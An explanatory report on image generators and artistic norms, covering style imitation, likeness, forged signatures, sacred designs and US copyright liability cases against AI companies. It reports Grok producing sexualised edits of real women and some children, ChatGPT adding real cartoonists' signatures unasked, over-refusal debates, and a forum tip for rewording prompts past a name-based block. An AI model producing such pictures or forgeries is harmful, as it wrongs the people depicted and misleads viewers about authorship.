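Good behaviour on familiar cases doesn't show that a model can judge before it draws, because it could have learned to avoid a few hundred famous characters without learning anything general about copying. A fair experiment would switch off the filters, remove any hidden instructions about copyright, and give the system ordinary requests that tend to evoke lesser-known characters. Researchers would then count how often it drew something other than those characters and check whether the client would still want the picture. OpenAI has already made most of this comparison for other kinds of prohibited pictures. The main thing missing is a set of ordinary prompts that tend to evoke existing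 characters, such as requests for a plumber, an otter or a unicorn.

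## Style, likeness, credit and sacred images

An illustrator who draws an original plumber for a game studio can still offend people by imitating a living colleague's style, giving the plumber a neighbour's face, adding another artist's signature, or covering the plumber's arms in patterns that only certain families may wear. Copyright covers these things partly or not at all, so human artists rely mostly on custom. The companies that run image generators have written most of the rules for them, and have often changed those rules after complaints.

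### Studio Ghibli and the living-artist rule

Within days of OpenAI adding image generation to GPT-4o in March 2025, people were turning family photos, pictures of pets and internet memes into images that looked like scenes from films by Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company behind *Spirited Away*. *Inside the history of ChatGPT’s viral Studio Ghibli-style images* (O'Brien and Parvini, 2025) reports that OpenAI largely encouraged the trend. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, switched to a Ghibli-style profile picture.

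ChatGPT refused to imitate Hayao Miyazaki, Studio Ghibli's co-founder, when a user named him, but it granted a request for the studio's style. OpenAI confirmed that it blocked the styles of individual living artists and permitted "broader studio styles". Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI Halts Studio Ghibli-Style Images Trend*, notes that OpenAI had already described the concern behind the refusal in the 2023 system card for DALL·E 3.

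ChatGPT applied OpenAI's policy on studio styles inconsistently. In tests for The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks artist names in image prompts but allows studio styles*, it answered some requests for Ghibli-style images with a copyright warning and others with a picture. The Decoder suspected that the warnings came from the language model's own tendencies, since OpenAI said it allowed such requests.

OpenAI defends the line on grounds of creative freedom and points to the fan art that people made. Another argument is that hundreds of people contribute to a studio's look, and animators routinely learn a house style that belongs to none of them personally. A freelance illustrator whose clients pay for a personal style has more to lose when software offers it for almost nothing. The University of Sydney's *ChatGPT's Studio Ghibli-style images show its creative power* (2025) adds that these generators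 are so powerful because they can work with styles, so banning all imitation would remove much of what users value.

The line between a living artist's style and a studio's is hard to defend for Studio Ghibli. Futurism points out that Miyazaki directed and animated most of its best-known films and is still alive. The rule therefore protected his name while allowing people to copy the look he created. Karla Ortiz, an artist who is suing other image generator companies, told O'Brien and Parvini that OpenAI was using Ghibli's name, work and reputation to promote its products. Her complaint would still apply even if a studio's style belonged to no individual artist.

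Critics also recirculated a 2016 remark in which Miyazaki called an AI animation "an insult to life itself". He was reacting to a zombie-like figure that dragged itself by its head and reminded him of a disabled friend. He said he never wanted the technology in his own work, but the remark is weak evidence of what he thinks of fans' pictures. Studio Ghibli had not commented when O'Brien and Parvini published their article.

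The refusal depends on names, much as filters for characters do. In the OpenAI forum post *GPT 4o image generation Hitting the "content policies" restrictions on literally EVERYTHING*, a user complained about a refused request for a picture in the style of the photographer Alex Webb. Another user explained the rule and suggested describing the look instead, for example as golden-orange sunlight filtering through a dusty haze. An illustrator who thought it wrong to imitate Webb would presumably object to the reworded request too.

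It is unclear how far the rule still applies in late 2026. OpenAI's September system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 doesn't mention artists' styles. In October, after Nieman Lab asked OpenAI about imitations of New Yorker cartoons, ChatGPT began showing a warning for such requests. The A.V. Club's *AI has come for comics on stage and in The New Yorker* quotes the warning, which refers to "similarity to third-party content". A magazine's house style is about as broad as a studio's, so OpenAI seems to have narrowed its exception, at least in this case.

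Adobe has a stricter rule for people who sell AI pictures through its stock library. As of June 2026, its *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters* prohibits them from using artists' names or phrases such as "in the style of" in their prompts. Adobe presumably sees the finished picture but not the prompt, so it has to rely largely on contributors' honesty.

### How closely models imitate named artists

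In *The Art That Poses Back* (March 2026), contemporary artists rated ChatGPT's imitations of three of their works and were not very impressed. On a scale from 1 to 10, they gave an average of 3.58 for how far they recognised their own style and 4.83 for aesthetic value. ChatGPT failed to reproduce the almost ethereal surface that one artist builds up by erasing and redrawing marks.

The grades varied widely between artists, who also have reasons to mark a machine's imitation harshly. But a low grade doesn't mean the imitation is harmless, because clients are less demanding than artists. On the site New York Cartoons, a cartoonist discusses a generator built specifically to make New Yorker cartoons and worries about the moment a client decides that "close enough" is good enough.

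Automatic measures would allow much larger tests, but they can mislead. One common approach converts pictures into lists of numbers and uses these to compare an imitation with an artist's real works. *Back to Back with a Copy* (Dinu, Mihail and colleagues, July 2026) applied this approach to imitations of twelve contemporary artists, using five computer vision models. It found that a newer image model matched the content of the originals better than an earlier one and produced more varied pictures. *When Style Similarity Scores Fail* (May 2026) tested a widely used score of this kind on pictures from four current models, including FLUX 3 and Nano Banana 2. The researchers chose four artists whose real works the score distinguishes well from other people's and four whose works it distinguishes badly. The table shows how often the score ranked the right artist first.

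| Artists | Real works | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Four whom the score distinguishes well | 23 of 24 | 88 of 95 |
| Four whom it distinguishes badly | 2 of 24 | 1 of 92 |

For artists in the second row, a low score doesn't show whether a model can imitate them, because their own work also scores low. A high score can be just as misleading. When the researchers asked for etchings on Francisco Goya's themes without naming him, the results still scored as matches for Goya, evidently because the score reflected the medium rather than his individual style.

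*The Art That Poses Back* has a similar weakness. It converts the artists' average grade into a distance of 0.642, compares this with an average of 0.648 from a computer vision model, and concludes that the two align perfectly. But two averages can agree by coincidence. The evidence would be stronger if the artists and the model gave their worst scores to the same pictures.

*Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) looked for features that recur across whole sets of pictures, which is closer to what people mean by a style. It found that simple prompts put about 20% of the prolific artists it studied at risk of having their styles copied by three popular models. Those models are now old and many of the artists were famous, so the figure is weak evidence of the risk to a lesser-known illustrator in late 2026.

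A company could in theory check styles in finished pictures as well as names in prompts. *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* (2025) tested whether software could tell from a picture alone which artist the prompt had named, using 1.95 million generated pictures and 110 artists. Trained classifiers did best on artists they had already seen, and prompts that named several artists were the hardest. A style filter would therefore have much the same weakness as a character filter, because it would work best for artists it had been built to recognize.

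### Faces of the living and the dead

Caricaturists draw politicians without asking, and few of their colleagues mind. The same colleagues would be appalled if an illustrator made a sexual picture of a private person from her holiday photos. They care about who the person is, what the picture shows and whether viewers might believe it.

OpenAI loosened its rules on likeness in 2025. It had tried to stop its DALL·E models from drawing any public figure. With GPT-4o, it allowed images of adult public figures, including for satire and political speech, and let those who objected opt out. It still tried to block photorealistic images of underage public figures. Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, explains in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that the company did not want to judge who was "important enough" for special treatment.

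An opt-out helps only people who know about it and expect someone to draw them. One of Jang's readers asked how it would work for "normal" figures. For them, OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (July 2025) matters more. It forbids users to edit pictures of any real individual without that person's explicit consent. The software can't check for consent, since a photo of a colleague looks much like a photo of the user.

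In late March 2025, soon after the Ghibli trend began, the White House posted a Ghibli-style image of a real woman crying as immigration officers arrested her. GZERO Media covered the post in its report on the trend. Most caricaturists would find the picture crueller than a joke about a president, because satirists generally consider the powerful fairer targets than people under arrest.

Dead people can't consent to being depicted or opt out. When OpenAI launched its video app Sora in the autumn of 2025, users needed permission to put living people in videos but could depict historical figures freely. They soon made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. and the comedian Robin Williams. Williams's daughter Zelda publicly asked people to stop sending her videos of her father. In October, after users had made disrespectful videos of King, OpenAI paused depictions of him at his estate's request. The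 company said there was a strong free speech interest in portraying historical figures, but that representatives of recently deceased public figures could ask it to block their likenesses.

This resembles the custom among biographers and portraitists, who usually take more care while close relatives are alive. But a biographer or portraitist can consider the family's feelings before starting, whereas Sora's arrangement required the family to find the videos and complain. Sora's arrangement also favours the famous, whose estates have lawyers.

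People disagreed far less about the norm in the case of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI. In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X replied to women's photos by asking Grok to show them in bikinis or with fewer clothes, and it often did. Some of the pictures sexualised children. xAI first restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, but this didn't establish whether the people pictured had consented. In mid-January, X said it had blocked Grok from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

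Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator, California's attorney general and the European Commission opened investigations that month. A competent illustrator would have declined such a request without a regulator's involvement, regardless of the subject's fame or the illustrator's knowledge of other people's work.

The technical problem is likely to get harder. OpenAI warns that, without safeguards, the greater realism of Images 2.5 could allow more convincing deepfakes of real people.

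### False signatures

Artists disagree about imitating someone's style, but hardly any would defend signing a picture with another person's name. ChatGPT has added such signatures for users who never asked for one.

In August 2026, after Dolly Parton's death, a fan asked ChatGPT for a New Yorker-style cartoon. The picture showed Parton entering heaven with the actor Tim Curry, and it carried the signature "BLOPER", which the New Yorker cartoonist Brendan Loper uses. It went viral on Facebook, and TechSpot reports that strangers wrote to Loper to ask whether the cartoon was his. Someone had warned him about another such picture in May.

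Nieman Lab documented that ChatGPT had reproduced the signatures of more than 15 cartoonists, including some who are dead. The Daily Cartoonist's *AI Now Scraping Signatures As Well As Cartoonists’ Styles* (2026) reprints a passage in which Loper told Nieman Lab that his signature is a "certificate of authenticity". People often repost cartoons without a caption or a link, so the signature may be the only thing that still identifies the artist.

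OpenAI declined to explain how its models had learned the signatures. The models probably learned them the way they learned Mario's cap, since a cartoonist's signature looks nearly the same from one drawing to the next. The New Yorker's parent company, Condé Nast, signed a licensing deal with OpenAI in 2024, but a spokesperson for the magazine said it had never allowed any developer to train language models on its cartoons.

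OpenAI's new guardrail addressed the wrong part of the problem, because it restricted the imitation of a style, which is generally lawful, and did not reliably stop forged signatures. Despite the warning about New Yorker-style cartoons, ChatGPT was still adding real cartoonists' signatures to some generic cartoons when Nieman Lab published its article. Stopping a model from adding any signature the user hasn't requested should be easier, because that doesn't require a list of cartoonists. Mark Mayerson, a reader of The Daily Cartoonist, suggested that cartoonists register their signatures as trademarks so that somebody would owe damages for forging them.

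People also use generators to deliberately take credit for others' work. The Daily Cartoonist describes someone working as ToonAmerica who ran drawings by the editorial cartoonists Pedro Molina and Rick McKee through AI, signed the nearly identical results and posted them on Facebook. The A.V. Club reports that the anonymous operators of an AI-generated woman copied the comedian George Brett Olson's jokes, movements and outfit colour, and that this did not violate Meta's terms of service. Comedians normally punish joke thieves through gossip and lost bookings, which don't work well against a performer who doesn't exist.

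### Marks that identify the tool

Developers have put more effort into showing that a picture came from AI than into showing whose work influenced it. OpenAI uses two kinds of mark in Images 2.5:

- **C2PA** is an industry standard for attaching a record of origin to a file. The software that creates or edits the picture adds a digitally signed statement, and a later viewer can check whether anyone has altered it. Someone who takes a screenshot gets a new file without the record.
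- **SynthID**, developed by Google DeepMind, hides a pattern in the picture itself. People can't see it, but a detector can often find it even after ordinary changes such as compression.

OpenAI says the two complement each other and acknowledges that neither is a complete solution. Either could have helped Loper, because a suspicious viewer who found it would have known that he hadn't drawn the Parton cartoon by hand. But most viewers don't check, and a visible signature is much more persuasive than an invisible watermark.

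Neither mark contains the name of any artist whose work influenced the picture, so neither provides the credit that chefs and fans expect of each other.

A label can also mislead when someone redraws an AI-generated picture by hand, which TechRadar's *People are now paying real artists to recreate AI-generated art* calls "human washing". The copy would carry no watermark, and the artist's signature on it would be genuine.

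### Sacred and restricted images

Religious communities disagree about which pictures are acceptable, and so do people within them. Christians have painted Jesus for most of their history. Many Hindus keep pictures of gods at home but object to seeing them on shoes or swimwear. Many Muslims oppose any depiction of Muhammad, although Persian and Ottoman artists made devotional paintings of him for centuries. In 2022 an instructor at Hamline University in Minnesota showed one of those paintings in an art history class, after warning her students. After a Muslim student complained, the university did not renew her contract, but the Muslim Public Affairs Council, an American advocacy group, defended her.

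OpenAI's published figures reveal very little about how its system handles such disagreements. The Images 2.5 system card puts religious figures and religious satire in an "other" category, along with fabricated or compromising depictions of real people, attempts to get around safeguards, and requests based on uploaded images. For the Sunburst model, 1.64% of the adversarial prompts in this category produced a violating picture that the checks missed, 23.9% led to a blocked picture, and 74.5% led to a harmless one. The rate of missed violations for Flare was 1.53%.

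Those figures don't measure how often the system produces offensive religious pictures, because OpenAI doesn't separate religion from the rest of the category or explain what would make a picture of a religious figure a violation. The prompts are also deliberately difficult, so ordinary requests should fail less often. OpenAI doesn't report wrongful refusals for this or the other categories, though they would matter to an art historian or a Sunday school teacher.

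OpenAI lists religious satire among the things the system "should be protected against", although in March 2025 it gave satire as a reason for allowing pictures of public figures. OpenAI may mean only the most hateful religious satire, but the system card doesn't explain why a cartoon mocking a bishop should be treated differently from one mocking a senator.

With Indigenous designs, the objection may instead depend on who makes the picture. In many Aboriginal communities in Australia, only people with inherited authority may paint particular stories or designs. In 1998, an Australian court considered a case in which a textile company had copied a painting by John Bulun Bulun. The judge did not accept that Bulun Bulun's clan co-owned the copyright, but found that the artist had a duty to the clan to protect the ritual knowledge in the painting.

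Māori tattooing offers a partial solution. Moko, the traditional tattoos, can record the wearer's ancestry, so anyone who copies a person's facial moko also copies a statement about that person's family. Many Māori tattooists use the word kirituhi for designs in a related style that carry no such meaning and that anyone may wear. An illustrator who wanted to draw a tattooed plumber could ask a Māori artist for a kirituhi design.

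An image model has no obvious way to learn this distinction, because both kinds of design may appear online with a caption such as "tribal tattoo". If a user asks for a warrior with a tattooed face, the model could therefore produce something close to a real family's pattern without the user knowing. This is an inference from how models learn from captions. OpenAI's published test categories do not mention Indigenous designs, so they offer no evidence either way.

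Even a willing company would find it awkward to build filters for sacred designs. Blocking a design usually requires examples of it, and some communities restrict who may see a sacred design as well as who may paint it, so supplying examples would break their own rule. They might prefer that developers leave such pictures out of the training data, but somebody would still have to recognise the pictures to exclude them.

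### The dispute over refusals

Jang's March 2025 essay is OpenAI's fullest defence of letting users generate more kinds of images. She argues that AI company employees "should not be the arbiters" of what people may create, partly because they can't foresee the uses people will find. A cautious company undervalues small everyday pleasures such as memes because they seem trivial next to a hypothetical disaster, and it never sees the good pictures that its refusals prevented.

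Jang adds that refusals can also cause offence. Earlier models rejected requests to make a person heavier or to make someone's eyes "look more Asian", which implied something was wrong with those features. A complete ban on swastikas would also block their use in history lessons. She therefore wants OpenAI to aim its restrictions at preventing real-world harm, with stronger protections for minors.

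This is a good argument against refusing whatever might upset somebody, but it is less useful for deciding what to do about artists' styles, which the essay doesn't discuss. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* notes that Jang didn't comment on copyright either. It also suggests that competition from xAI, whose generator had very few restrictions, may have influenced the new policy.

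Most artists who criticise OpenAI don't address Jang's essay, but their complaints are relevant to it. Ortiz says that companies like OpenAI don't care about artists' livelihoods, and lost income is a real-world harm. The cartoonist Jason Adam Katzenstein told Nieman Lab that the imitation New Yorker cartoons are meant to make cartoonists obsolete "because we cost money and take time". Jackson reports that by March 2025 more than 47,500 artists had signed an October 2024 statement against unlicensed training on their work. Jang's point about unseen losses also supports the artists, because nobody sees the drawings that an illustrator never made after losing a commission.

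OpenAI has since emphasised what users contribute. In September 2026 Adele Li, its product lead for images, said in Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026) that the new sketching tool and templates were meant to make people less passive. She hopes users will express "their own individualism". That might lead to fewer pictures that look like someone else's, but it doesn't address some artists' objection that the company trained on their work without paying them.

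Not all artists want more refusals. The Daily Cartoonist describes two working cartoonists, Joe Dworetzky and Mark Fiore, who use AI as an assistant. In *Image Generation Policy Limits My Creative Freedom*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a fan creator complains that ChatGPT blocks original characters set in the worlds of anime series such as *Dragon Ball*. The writer considers this normal fan culture as long as nobody claims the character is official. A rule strict enough to satisfy Ortiz would probably feel like censorship to this fan.

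### Choosing whose norm to follow

One way a company with users worldwide could settle such conflicts is to follow the strictest community on every subject. This would offend the fewest people, but the company would have to refuse most political cartoons and the art historian's request for a Persian miniature.

A company could vary its rules by country. X, for example, said it would restrict some of Grok's pictures where they were illegal. This works better for laws than for customs. Muslims who object to pictures of Muhammad live in nearly every country, and a picture made in one place can spread worldwide within minutes.

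An image generator could let users choose which norms it follows, as clients do when they pick a tattooist or a comedy writer. A fan could select a setting that allows fan art, while a game studio could select one that avoids every existing character and recognisable personal style. This would suit the studio, which wants the restraint, but it would not protect the women whose photos people sent to Grok, because the people causing the harm would be the ones choosing the setting.

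The remaining option is to let the affected person decide. Consent works best for faces, since each living person can give or refuse permission, and an opt-in rule protects even people who have never heard of the company. It works fairly well for an artist's style, provided the software can recognise that style. There may be no single person to ask about a sacred image. An Aboriginal clan may have recognised custodians of a design, but no person or organisation can decide on behalf of all Muslims.

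## What the law asks, and of whom

Copyright law restricts what people do with a picture, such as copying it, selling it or displaying it in public. Whether an image of Mario infringes can therefore depend on who uses it and how, but a generator has to draw it or refuse before anyone has used it. Courts also have to decide whose conduct to judge, because a user types the prompt and a company's software makes the picture. Courts in different countries have begun to reach different answers.

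### One Mario, four uses

Suppose someone asks for Mario fixing a sink and gets a picture of him slumped on a flooded kitchen floor, reading the instructions for a wrench. The user could do any of these things with it:

- keep it in a private folder of sketches
- publish it in a web comic that mocks the world's most famous plumber for never doing any plumbing
- print it on T-shirts and sell them
- put it in an advertisement for bathroom fittings, with a licence from Nintendo

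The picture is substantially similar to Nintendo's character in every use, because it shows Mario's face, cap and overalls. Two of the four fair use factors also hardly change from one use to another. Mario is a highly creative work, which favours Nintendo, and the picture takes the whole character. The other two factors, the purpose of the use and its effect on Nintendo's market, do vary, and neither can be seen in the picture.

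| Use | Purpose | Effect on Nintendo's market | Likely result in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private sketch | Practice or amusement | Almost none | Fair use |
| Parody | Comment on Mario | Small, since it replaces nothing Nintendo sells | Fair use |
| T-shirt for sale | Profit from Mario's appeal | Replaces licensed shirts | Infringement |
| Licensed advertisement | Advertising | Nintendo agreed to it | Lawful without fair use |

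The private sketch is still a copy, and American law has no general exception for private copies of pictures. It is probably fair use, because nobody pays for it and Nintendo loses nothing. Courts rarely get to confirm this because hardly anyone sues over private sketches.

The leading case on parody is *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), about 2 Live Crew's version of "Oh, Pretty Woman". The Supreme Court held that even a commercial parody can be fair use and that a parodist may borrow enough to make the target recognisable. It distinguished parody, which comments on the borrowed work, from satire, which uses the work to comment on something else and needs more justification. A comic about Mario's failure to fix sinks is a parody. If the joke were about what plumbers charge, the artist would find it harder to justify using Mario. The Court also held that only substitution counts as market harm,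 so Nintendo couldn't claim such harm because the comic's ridicule put readers off Mario.

*Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023) limits how far an artist can rely on having added something new. The Andy Warhol Foundation had licensed one of Warhol's portraits of Prince, based on Lynn Goldsmith's photograph, to a magazine publisher. The Supreme Court found that the first fair use factor favoured Goldsmith despite the difference in style, because both pictures were used to illustrate magazine articles about Prince. By the same reasoning, the T-shirt seller can't rely on the flooded kitchen being a new scene, since the shirt serves the same purpose as Nintendo's own merchandise.

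The Court ruled only on the magazine licence and gave no opinion on whether Warhol was entitled to make the portraits. It wrote that "the same copying may be fair when used for one purpose but not another". A magistrate judge repeated this principle in June 2026 in the film studios' case against Midjourney, according to Rebecca Tushnet's *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (2026).

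One actual dispute resembles the fourth use, but without the licence. Alcon Entertainment, a company behind *Blade Runner 2049*, refused to let Tesla use the film's imagery at a promotional event. It alleges that Tesla and Elon Musk then had an AI generator make a similar picture, with about five hours to spare. Loeb & Loeb's *Alcon Entertainment, LLC v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) reports that Tesla and Musk argued that the pictures were not similar enough and that the use was fair, but the court refused to dismiss the case. People who publish a generated picture can evidently face the same claims as people who publish a drawing.

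### What software can settle at the moment of drawing

Midjourney is right that software usually can't tell whether a user has a lawful purpose, but that doesn't mean infringement always depends on what the user then does with the image.

The game studio that asked for "a plumber in a video game" wasn't trying to comment on Mario, so it can't claim parody if it publishes the result. It infringes even if nobody there recognised him, just as George Harrison did by using a tune he had forgotten hearing. Ignorance affects only the damages. If the copyright owner chooses statutory damages, American law normally allows $750 to $30,000 per work, but a court can award as little as $200 against an innocent infringer and as much as $150,000 against a wilful one. A generator therefore has good reason to avoid producing Mario in response to such a request, whatever the user plans to do with the image.

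The company also needs a justification for its own conduct, separate from the subscriber's. In 1996 an American appeals court ruled against a commercial copy shop that had sold students bound extracts from books. The shop argued that the students could have copied the extracts themselves for study, but the court judged the shop's own commercial copying and found that it was not fair use. A judge who compared an image generator to the copy shop could hold the company liable for a picture of Mario that the subscriber was free to keep privately, while a judge who compared it to a self-service photocopier would consider only the subscriber's conduct.

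### Copyrights that expire and a licence that never started

A picture that needs permission today may not need it once the copyright expires. Under American law, copyright in a work made by a company's employees generally lasts 95 years from publication. The earliest Mickey Mouse entered the public domain in January 2024, and the earliest Betty Boop, from 1930, followed in January 2026. Mario first appeared in 1981, so his earliest version should enter the public domain at the start of 2077. Later additions to a character remain protected for longer, and other countries calculate the term differently. A filter that follows the law would therefore need a date, a version and a country for every character, and one that blocks all requests for "Mickey Mouse" refuses some lawful pictures.

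Licences can change faster. In December 2025 Disney and OpenAI announced a three-year agreement under which users of Sora and ChatGPT could generate more than 200 characters from Disney, Marvel, Pixar and *Star Wars*. Disney also said it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI. The same day, Disney sent Google its legal letter about Disney characters. Fortune (2025) reported that Bob Iger, then Disney's chief executive, explained the difference by saying OpenAI had agreed to a licensing fee and safety guardrails.

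The agreement lasted about three months. On 24 March 2026 OpenAI said it would discontinue Sora and that it and Disney were winding down their partnership, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). Bloomberg describes the deal as consisting entirely of stock warrants (rights to buy shares) rather than a cash fee. The Express Tribune's *Disney’s $1B OpenAI deal collapses as Sora shutdown halts partnership* (2026) cites insiders who said the companies never finalised the deal and no money changed hands.

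404 Media's *Disney's OpenAI Sora Disaster Shows AI Will Not Save Hollywood* adds that users never got to make anything with the characters. ChatGPT's refusal to draw Snow White in December 2025 therefore looks better in hindsight. The writer who objected to the refusal had read about a licence, but the companies had not planned to let users work with the characters until early 2026.

Such a licence would have given users permission to draw a named character, which no filter can do. It would have done little for the game studio, which needs its own plumber character. Permission to share fan videos of a character is also much narrower than permission to sell a game with that character in it.

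### Lawful pictures that filters block

At least three of the four uses of Mario are probably lawful, and a filter that recognises him blocks all four. Midjourney relies on this point when it defends fan art and social criticism. Disney, Universal and Midjourney's *Joint Rule 26(f) Report* (2025) is a court filing in which each side sets out its position. In it, Midjourney adds that the studios' own employees and partners may have made some of the pictures, and that visual effects companies working for the studios use its image generator professionally.

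The broader argument against filters concerns free expression, because American courts treat fair use as one of the features that keep copyright compatible with free speech. A filter doesn't apply the four fair use factors or let users argue their case, and most users whose parody it rejects will never learn which rule they broke. It also restricts some people more than others, since a professional cartoonist can draw Mario by hand while someone who can't draw depends on the software.

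The EU's 2019 copyright directive already addresses the problem for websites that host users' uploads. It requires that measures against infringing uploads not block lawful ones, including parody. In 2022 the EU's highest court upheld those rules but said that a filter that cannot adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful material would be incompatible with freedom of expression. The rules were written for uploads rather than generators, but a filter that only checks whether an image looks like Mario would struggle to meet that standard.

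Rights holders can reasonably reply that a company that declines to draw Mario does not stop anyone else from drawing him, and that illustrators turn down such jobs too. In a 2001 case about copying DVDs, an American appeals court said that fair use does not guarantee people their preferred method of copying. Midjourney's alternative, in which owners report individual images, would also be burdensome. The magistrate judge in its case referred to tens of millions of subscriber prompts associated with the studios' works.

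The reply is most convincing for descriptive requests, since someone who asked for a plumber loses nothing by getting a different one. It is weaker for named requests, especially if every major company blocks the same characters. Users could then go elsewhere only by learning to draw or running a downloaded model at home.

### Direct liability: who makes the copy?

American law distinguishes direct infringers, who do the copying, from people responsible for someone else's infringement. Direct liability requires no knowledge or bad intent, so it is the more dangerous claim for a company whose software makes millions of pictures. A plaintiff must still show volitional conduct, which roughly means that the defendant, and not just its customer, caused the copying.

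The best precedent for Midjourney's view that its users make the images is a 2008 appeals court ruling on a cable company's remote video recorder. The company owned and ran the machines, but the court held that the customer who pressed the record button made the copy.

A video recorder, however, saves the programme the customer picked, while a generator supplies most of the picture itself. In their suit against MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the image and video generator Hailuo AI, the film studios allege that the generator's pictures contain costumes, backgrounds and other details that no prompt specified, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026). The argument is even stronger when a user asks for a video-game plumber and gets Mario, because Mario came from the company's choice of training pictures and the way it trained the model.

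On 22 May 2026 Judge Stanley Blumenfeld Jr. refused to dismiss the case against MiniMax. He found that examples made by the studios' lawyers plausibly showed that Hailuo readily produces infringing images when prompted. He also allowed the claim about training to proceed. The ruling shows that a claim over generated characters can survive a motion to dismiss, but it does not establish that MiniMax infringed anything, because at this stage the judge had to assume that the studios' allegations were true.

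Under direct liability, safeguards help a company only indirectly. A filter that stops nine copies out of ten reduces the number of infringements, but it is no defence to the tenth. It may help show that the infringement was not wilful, which considerably lowers the maximum damages.

### *Cox* and responsibility for users

If users make the copies, the company may still be secondarily liable. One form of this liability, contributory infringement, concerns those who help or encourage an infringer. The Supreme Court narrowed it sharply in *Cox v. Sony* on 25 March 2026.

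Record companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, because its customers were sharing music illegally. Over two years they sent it 163,148 infringement notices, and Cox cut off 32 subscribers. A jury awarded $1 billion. Rzonca, Jacobs and Simler (2026), in *In Vacating $1 Billion Judgment, the Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement*, explain that the lower courts had considered it enough for Cox to keep supplying a service that it knew customers would use to infringe. The Supreme Court disagreed. It required intent, which a plaintiff can now prove in only two ways:

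1. The company induced infringement, meaning that it actively encouraged it through specific acts.
2. The company tailored its service to infringement, so that the service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

The second route is nearly useless against a general image generator, which can also draw plumber characters that nobody owns. It might work against a narrower tool. In May 2026 a court let authors pursue NVIDIA over scripts that allegedly did nothing except download and prepare a dataset containing pirated books (Frankfurt Kurnit, 2026). NVIDIA had pointed out that the toolkit as a whole had many lawful uses, but the authors had based their claim on the scripts. A downloadable add-on that exists only to make a model draw Mario would be a similarly narrow target.

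*Cox* gives companies less legal reason to build safeguards. A company is no longer a contributory infringer merely because it knows about infringement and does little to prevent it, and the Court said that ignoring the usual procedure for removing material is not a basis for liability either. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Court treated a file-sharing company's failure to develop filters as support for other evidence that it wanted people to infringe, but said the failure would not have been enough on its own.

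Safeguards may still be useful as evidence. Six days after *Cox*, a court in California let a photographer continue suing Twitter for allegedly ignoring more than 100 notices. The court distinguished Twitter from Cox, which had at least tried to discourage its customers from infringing. That reasoning fits awkwardly with the Supreme Court's refusal to base liability on inaction, and other judges may not follow it. Until an appeals court decides, a company with a working complaints process is safer than one that does nothing.

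The first effects outside the film industry favoured AI companies. The New York Times dropped its contributory claim against OpenAI after OpenAI argued that the newspaper could not meet the new standard, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026). In August 2026 the judge refused to let the Times and the Daily News add new theories against Microsoft, according to the same site's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026).

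### Advertising Mario, and profiting from him

Midjourney filed a motion seeking a similar result in July 2026, arguing that the film studios' contributory claim fails under *Cox* because nothing shows that Midjourney encouraged users to make infringing pictures. MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026) reports that the studios responded in August that their complaints contain plenty of allegations of intent and that the motion does not address vicarious liability, the other form of secondary liability. MLex's *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026) reports Midjourney's reply that the studios rely on unreasonable inferences and on other people's actions. The motion was still pending in mid-October, according to PayAuthors.

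The MiniMax ruling, which came after *Cox*, shows what can count as encouragement. MiniMax marketed Hailuo as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket" and used the film studios' characters in its advertisements. *AI Back in Court* (Kastner, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company also allegedly sponsored tutorials on making clips such as Spider-Man and Supergirl kissing in a park. Blumenfeld held that such targeted advertising was enough for the contributory claim to proceed. Midjourney's best hope is that the judge will distinguish advertising a character from merely running a service that draws him.

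Even a complete win on the motion would leave the vicarious claim in place. A company is vicariously liable if it can control the infringement and profits directly from it, regardless of intent. The appeals court rejected this claim against Cox because its customers paid the same monthly fee whatever they did online. The film studios think Midjourney is different. Sterne Kessler's *The Media Empire Strikes Back* outlines their argument that famous characters attract subscribers, that heavier use leads people to buy more expensive subscriptions, and that Midjourney could police the pictures but chose not to. The studios say the company's revenue reached $300 million in 2024.

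Having the technology to filter may help to prove one of the two elements of a vicarious liability claim against a company, because it gives the company some control over its users' copying. It is still sensible to use it, because preventing infringement reduces what the company could be liable for. A company is in the worst position if it builds a safeguard and then switches it off, which the studios say Midjourney did when it dropped its block on animating their characters after about two months.

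Disney has also had to defend itself against this kind of argument. An appeals court found enough evidence for a jury to conclude that Disney had control over infringement by a visual effects contractor on *Beauty and the Beast*. The same court would hear any appeal in the Midjourney case. Manatt's *Ninth Circuit Strikes Cautionary Note for Studios in the AI Age* warns that the decision could cause trouble for both film studios and technology providers.

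In addition to seeking damages, the studios have asked the court to prohibit Midjourney from offering its service without measures that prevent copies of their works. Georgetown Law notes that such an order could force at least a temporary shutdown.

### How hard the studios had to try

Evidence about safeguards is less useful if one side can keep it private. Midjourney wanted every prompt the film studios had tried while preparing their complaints, including those that did not produce a usable example. If the studios' lawyers needed hundreds of attempts to get one image of Darth Vader, that would suggest the generator produces copyrighted characters much less readily than if he appeared on the first try.

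On 15 June 2026 the magistrate judge ruled that the studios must disclose the prompts behind the images in their complaints, and the other images those prompts produced, but not the attempts they left unused. Disclosing those attempts would reveal the lawyers' strategy, which American procedure protects. The judge also considered the unused prompts insignificant compared with the tens of millions from subscribers, which the parties were arranging to sample statistically. Midjourney asked the district judge to review another part of the ruling, which limited what the company could learn about the studios' own use of AI, according to Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026).

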